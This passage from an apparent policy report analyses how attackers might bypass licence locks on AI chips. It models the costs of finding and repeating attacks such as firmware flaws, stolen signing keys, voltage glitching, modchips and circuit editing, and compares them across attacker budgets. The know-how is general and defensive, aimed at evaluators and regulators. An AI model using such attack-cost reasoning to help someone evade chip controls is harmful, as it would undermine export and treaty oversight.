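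*EUCLEAK*, a conference talk (Roche, 2025), lists 12 new certificates and appears to mark nine of them as covering chips with a vulnerable version of the code. One certificate can cover several versions, so new buyers did not necessarily receive the vulnerable one. A licence issuer should therefore check the exact software version as well as the certificate.

This kind of attack would threaten a guarded processor that signs attestations, but not Petrie's basic security block, which has no signing key. Secure elements are deliberately simple, which makes them easier to audit. An evaluator who missed a flaw in one is unlikely to find every flaw in a more complex AI accelerator.

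### No evaluation profile for AI chips yet

A protection profile is a reusable set of security requirements for one type of product. The European Commission recommends profiles for passports, electronic signatures, payment terminals and the tachographs that record lorry drivers' hours, but none for AI chips. Nobody appears to have published a proposal for one. The closest recommended profile is probably the one for a secure subsystem inside a larger chip, since flexHEG's guarantee processor is roughly that. An enclosure around the whole AI chip would be closer to the hardware security modules that banks use, which also have recommended profiles.

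In 2026, BSI certified an updated security-chip profile developed by the industry association Eurosmart, according to Eurosmart's announcement, *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (2026). An AI-chip profile could reuse requirements like these for the security module, but would need new ones for the rest of the disable path. The most important would be to demonstrate that the chip can't run useful computation without a licence, with an agreed limit on how much speed it may retain once disabled. Without that limit, a manufacturer and a regulator could disagree about whether a chip that still ran at 5% of its normal speed had passed.

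## What a test result means for attackers with different budgets

Smartcard laboratories score an attack by adding the effort of finding it to the effort of repeating it. An owner of 10,000 AI chips would pay to find the attack once and to repeat it 10,000 times, so he can learn little from the combined score. Anyone who wants to know which attackers a lock would stop needs the two costs separately.

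### Finding an attack and repeating it

Let $F$ be the one-off cost of finding a working attack, including salaries, equipment and the samples ruined along the way. Let $m$ be the cost of applying it to each further chip, and $N$ the number of chips the attacker wants to run. The total cost and the cost per chip are

$$C = F + N \times m \qquad\qquad \frac{C}{N} = \frac{F}{N} + m$$

Petrie designs against unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so this example uses $N$ = 10,000 and assumes that finding the attack costs $10 million. If each chip then costs $500 to unlock, the total is $15 million, or $1,500 a chip. If each chip costs $50,000 to unlock, the total is $510 million, or $51,000 a chip. These figures are illustrative, since no published test appears to give either cost for an AI chip. At the $30,000 chip price assumed earlier, which is also a round figure and not a quoted price,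 the cheaper attack adds 5% to what the owner paid for the chips, and the more expensive one costs 1.7 times as much as the chips.

A commercial evader would pay for the cheaper attack, but would pay for the more expensive one only if each unlocked chip could earn more than $81,000. Petrie's main attacker is a covert project with about $1 billion that wants the computing power and doesn't need to make a profit. It could buy 10,000 chips for $300 million, unlock them with the more expensive attack for $510 million, and have $190 million left. A lock that makes smuggling unprofitable can therefore still fail against this attacker.

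The repetition cost also has to include chips that the attacker destroys. If each attempt costs $w$ in work, a chip costs $p$, and a fraction $L$ of the chips don't survive, then each working chip costs

$$m = \frac{w + Lp}{1-L}$$

If a chip costs $30,000 and the work on each one costs $500, losing one chip in ten raises $m$ from $500 to about $3,900, and losing half raises it to $31,000. For an expensive chip, the loss rate can matter far more than the technician's wages, and a laboratory that has unlocked only one sample knows almost nothing about that rate.

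### How the routes compare

The table applies the formula to six routes. All the costs are invented, and only the pattern matters.

| Route | Cost of finding ($F$) | Cost of repeating ($m$) | Per chip, for 100 chips | Per chip, for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware flaw | $2 million | $10 | $20,010 | $210 |
| Stolen signing key | $5 million | Almost nothing | $50,000 | $500 |
| Fault attack on a bench | $500,000 | $1,000 | $6,000 | $1,050 |
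| The same fault attack, built into a modchip | $1.5 million | $150 | $15,150 | $300 |
| Editing the circuit of one security module | $5 million | $50,000 | $100,000 | $50,500 |
| Change made at the factory | $20 million | Nothing | $200,000 | $2,000 |

With these numbers, an owner of 100 chips would attack them on a bench, while an owner of 10,000 would look for a firmware flaw. A laboratory that tests only one route may therefore miss the one a particular attacker would use.

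Once an attacker has an exploit for a firmware flaw like AMD's, or a stolen signing key, using it again costs almost nothing. Petrie suggests a different key for each batch of chips, which limits what one stolen key can unlock. But if the issuer keeps all the keys in the same vault, a single theft could expose the keys for every batch.

If each chip has its own key, a key taken from one chip is less useful to an attacker, but it can still defeat a location check. To prevent this, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying each GPU by physical peculiarities of its hardware. An attacker would then have to imitate the hardware, which may be harder than copying a key. The method recognised GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, but such tests can't show how well it would work against someone trying to fool it.

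A fault attack has to be repeated on every chip, but each chip may need little work. In the experiments on AMD's Secure Processor, the longest average wait for a successful glitch was 46.5 minutes. At that rate, glitching 10,000 processors would take 7,750 hours, or about a month on ten benches. If a technician needed two hours to prepare each server (another invented figure), ten technicians could finish the job in a year. The owner would also have to leave the equipment attached, because the processor checks its firmware again at every start.

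In a supply-chain attack, the factory repeats the change on every chip at no extra cost to the attacker.

### How automation moves an attack from one class to another

Automation usually raises the cost of finding an attack and lowers the cost of repeating it. In the table, turning the bench attack into a modchip costs an extra $1 million and saves $850 a chip, so it saves money overall for anyone with more than about 1,180 chips. A laboratory might correctly report that an attack needs an expert, a bench and half a day per chip, but the report would be out of date once somebody designed the modchip.

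On the Supermicro server described earlier, software could cause voltage faults that had once required bench equipment, so an attacker could repeat the attack by running a program. Testers who find a glitch that works should therefore check whether any software on the server can produce the same disturbance.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that prices are also falling for scanning electron microscopes and for the focused ion beams that can rewire a finished chip. They add that chip factories need such tools to investigate faulty products, so the industry keeps improving equipment that attackers can also use. As a countermeasure, they suggest embedding parts in materials that are hard to work with, which would make it expensive to modify chips on an industrial scale. Such a material might do little to stop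 an expert who has a month to work on one chip, but it could keep $m$ high for an owner with thousands of chips.

### Ways of ranking attackers

RAND, an American research organisation, published the most detailed scale of attackers, with five categories, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report on protecting the files that contain a trained AI model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same categories for the theft of research ideas. The last column of the table shows each budget divided by 10,000 chips.

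| Category | People and time | Budget for one operation, up to | Budget per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person for several days | $1,000 | $0.10 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One person for several weeks | $10,000 | $1 |
| OC3: criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people for several months | $1 million | $100 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people for a year | $10 million | $1,000 |
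| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people for years | $1 billion | $100,000 |

Each category has a matching security level. For instance, a system at Security Level 3 can probably stop an OC3 operation. RAND defines Level 5 more cautiously, as a system that would plausibly stop most top-priority state operations.

Ansari ranks attackers by method and gives no budgets. Commercial actors mostly attack the system's logic, by altering badly protected firmware or exploiting mistakes in how the chip checks a licence. Well-resourced non-state groups also glitch the voltage and measure power use, but only on selected chips. States can also edit circuits, probe the wiring inside a chip and reverse-engineer the whole design.

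The sources disagree most about how much an attacker without state backing can spend. RAND gives criminal syndicates $1 million, while Petrie gives a covert project $1 billion, the same as RAND's top category of state. Both figures may be reasonable, because RAND describes a group breaking into somebody else's network and Petrie describes a project that intends to use a whole data centre's worth of chips. A smuggler doesn't fit RAND's scale well either. The $15 million attack described above would exceed the budget RAND gives a standard state operation, but it would be a sensible investment for anyone with $300 million worth of locked chips.

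The sources also assume different kinds of access. RAND's criminal hackers start with no access to the organisation they attack, whereas the owner of a locked chip can work on it directly. RAND's closest equivalent to that owner is the insider, who has little money but a lot of access. The state attackers differ in how much they hide. Petrie's state attacks its own chips openly, Ansari's wants to avoid leaving evidence, and RAND's usually works in secret against a foreign company.

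For these reasons, surviving a $10 million laboratory campaign doesn't justify rating a chip "Security Level 4". The levels suit the licence issuer much better, since it is an organisation guarding a secret from outsiders. Even so, one of RAND's assumptions doesn't apply to the issuer. A frontier model fills terabytes, so its owner has a fair chance of noticing somebody copying it, but a signing key is only a few dozen bytes long, so copying it is harder to notice. The issuer can compensate by keeping the key in a device that signs licences without releasing the key.

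Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords and configuration mistakes or deceive staff. They worried most about human spies and careless employees. If an issuer is vulnerable to these methods, an attacker may get unlimited licences for far less than the price of a glitching laboratory. Protection against the top category of attackers takes years to build. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) begins with measures that take long to prepare, such as building facilities and buying hardware, so that Level 5 remains possible by 2028 or 2029.

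Ratings at the top of any of these scales are the least certain. RAND's experts agreed reasonably well about what the three weaker categories of attacker could do, but much less about the two state categories. They also disagreed widely about physical intrusion, supply-chain attacks and side channels, the methods that matter most for a locked chip.

### Do physical attacks by states scale?

Ansari argues that editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible, even for a very capable state. Ansari considers a backdoor that the factory copies into a whole production run the more serious danger.

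The argument is strong for Petrie's scattered blocks. Suppose a chip has 10,000 of them, the attacker must disable just over half, and each edit takes ten minutes, which is probably an underestimate. One chip would then occupy a machine for about 35 days. To unlock 10,000 chips within a year, a state would need about 950 machines running day and night.

The claim that physical attacks do not scale is weaker for a single guarded processor. If a machine could open the enclosure and edit the circuit in one day, 27 machines could unlock about 10,000 chips in a year. At an invented price of $5 million each, the machines would cost about $135 million, which a state could afford if it badly wanted the computing power. Whether physical attacks scale therefore depends partly on the design, and testers can check this by timing the work on several chips.

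The claim also doesn't cover every kind of physical work. Ansari includes reverse engineering among the state's methods, but a state needs to reverse-engineer a design only once. If it took 100 chips apart and found a firmware flaw, the destroyed chips would be part of $F$, and the finished attack could be distributed as a file. Extracting a secret that many chips share would have the same effect. Glitching needs no editing, and the AMD figures suggest that ten technicians might be enough.

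A test report that prices equipment as though every attacker had to buy it new will also overstate what an attack costs a state. RAND points out that states develop capabilities and use them repeatedly, so one more attack costs them much less than the whole programme did. If a $100 million laboratory serves 20 projects, each project's share is $5 million.

### Evidence of tampering as a goal

O'Gara and colleagues call hardware tamper-resistant if tampering with it costs more than some attackers can afford, and tamper-evident if an inspector can notice tampering quickly and cheaply. Ansari would use both, so that the lock makes evasion more expensive than compliance for commercial and other non-state attackers and leaves evidence for inspectors to find if a state tampers with it.

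If the attacker is a cloud company that could get a licence but would rather not pay for it, it makes sense for a designer to compare the cost of evasion with the cost of compliance. A smuggler can't get a licence, so the designer has to compare the cost of the attack with the smuggler's profit.

How well tamper evidence deters an owner depends on how much the owner fears discovery. CNAS (2024), in a January report on controls built into AI chips, distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. Attackers in minimally adversarial settings spend little and are anxious not to be caught. Covert attackers spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and open attackers don't care who knows. CNAS considers tamper-evident chips a promising and fairly feasible next step that could be enough in some cases. Such chips would not restrain an openly adversarial owner, such as a state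 that has left a treaty.

The size of the penalty matters too. If a company would gain $100 million by unlocking its chips and inspectors had a 50% chance of finding out, discovery would have to cost the company more than $100 million to make the scheme unprofitable on average. With a 10% chance, it would have to cost more than $900 million.

The attacks that are cheapest to repeat often leave the least evidence. Opening an enclosure or editing a circuit leaves marks that an inspector can look for, but an attacker can run a chip with a forged licence, or with altered firmware that disappears at the next restart, without touching the hardware. Tamper evidence therefore works best against laborious physical attacks, which are already hard to carry out on 10,000 chips, and the kill switch itself has to resist the other attacks.

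O'Gara and colleagues describe an enclosure whose tiny manufacturing irregularities generate a secret key. Damaging the enclosure changes the key, so the chip can no longer decrypt what it needs to start. The damage also stays visible to inspectors. The enclosure can protect a chip in storage without a battery. They note that researchers haven't tested such protections extensively on hot, fast AI chips, and propose starting with reprogrammable chips if manufacturers won't cooperate.

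People involved in a violation may reveal it even if technical checks miss it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that attackers will be able to get around technical checks, both in the chips and in devices attached to them, until research makes substantial progress. They want states to combine those checks with whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence work. These additional methods are more likely to expose a violation that needs many accomplices. If each accomplice had an independent 5% chance of reporting the scheme, the probability of exposure would be 40% with ten technicians and over 99% with 100. A single administrator who installed altered firmware would probably keep it secret.

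### What a test report has to disclose

A reader can estimate $F$ and $m$ only if the laboratory publishes the following:

- the scope: which parts of the disable path it tested, on which version, and whether it tested for false stops
- the access it had to documents, source code, test keys and chips with protections turned off
- the hours that people spent, by level of skill, and the hours that equipment ran unattended
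- the equipment, with the cost of renting as well as buying it
- the number of samples, including those it destroyed
- the failures: every method that didn't work, with the number of attempts, so that readers can apply the $3/n$ rule
- the cost of repetition, measured by someone other than the finder on chips that the finder hasn't touched.

None of this requires the laboratory to publish the settings or code that make an attack work.

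The number of samples is easy to overlook, but a small sample can leave the repetition cost $m$ very uncertain. Suppose a report discloses that a technician followed the finder's instructions on six chips, unlocking five and destroying one, in 30 hours at $50 an hour. Labor comes to $300 per unlocked chip and the lost chip adds $6,000 per unlocked chip, so the best estimate of $m$ is $6,300. But one loss in six is consistent with a true loss rate from 0.4% to 64%. The repetition cost could therefore be as low as about $370 or higher than $50,000, so the reader can't tell whether the attack would appeal to a smuggler. Testing another 50 chips would narrow the range greatly, but could cost up to $1.5 million if the laboratory had to buy them.

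### Tests and attackers compared

The table assumes a competent test and a full report. A pass means that the testers found no successful attack.

| Test | What a pass supports against a commercial evader | Against a covert group with up to $1 billion | Against a state | What a failure proves | What neither result addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design review and simulated faults | No easy bypass in the parts reviewed | Resistance to the modelled faults | Little, if the state can cause other faults or has altered the files | Every chip built from the design will share the weakness, though it may be hard to exploit | Changes during manufacture; the real power supply |
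| Firmware, rollback and reset tests | Known kinds of copyable attack don't work | The same, unless the group pays for a longer search | Little, since a state may keep flaws secret for years | One attack may work on every chip with that firmware | Physical faults; stolen keys |
| Fault injection | Cheap bench attacks are unlikely to pay | Resistance to the methods and settings tried | Little about better tools or circuit editing | An attack exists at the measured cost or less | Software flaws; later automation |
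| Inspection of chips and seals | No accomplice has visibly altered a large share of the shipment | The same | No visible change in many chips; a few altered ones could escape | Someone altered a chip or seal, or the reference is wrong | Flaws in the approved design; software attacks |
| Public challenge | Cheap attacks are less likely, if capable people tried hard | Little, because the group can outspend the prize | Almost nothing | An attack exists at about the winner's cost | Excluded methods; attacks that finders kept or sold |
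| Certification | Resistance up to the certified level, within the tested scope | Some resistance, if repetition is expensive too | Little about secret methods | The chip falls short of that level, even if the attack is hard to repeat | Computing circuits outside the scope; often false stops |
| Attempted theft of the issuer's key | Ordinary intrusion and deception of staff are unlikely to succeed | Resistance to a team like the testers', but not to much larger bribes | Little, unless the issuer has built state-level protection | A thief could license any chip that trusts the key | Every weakness in the chip itself |
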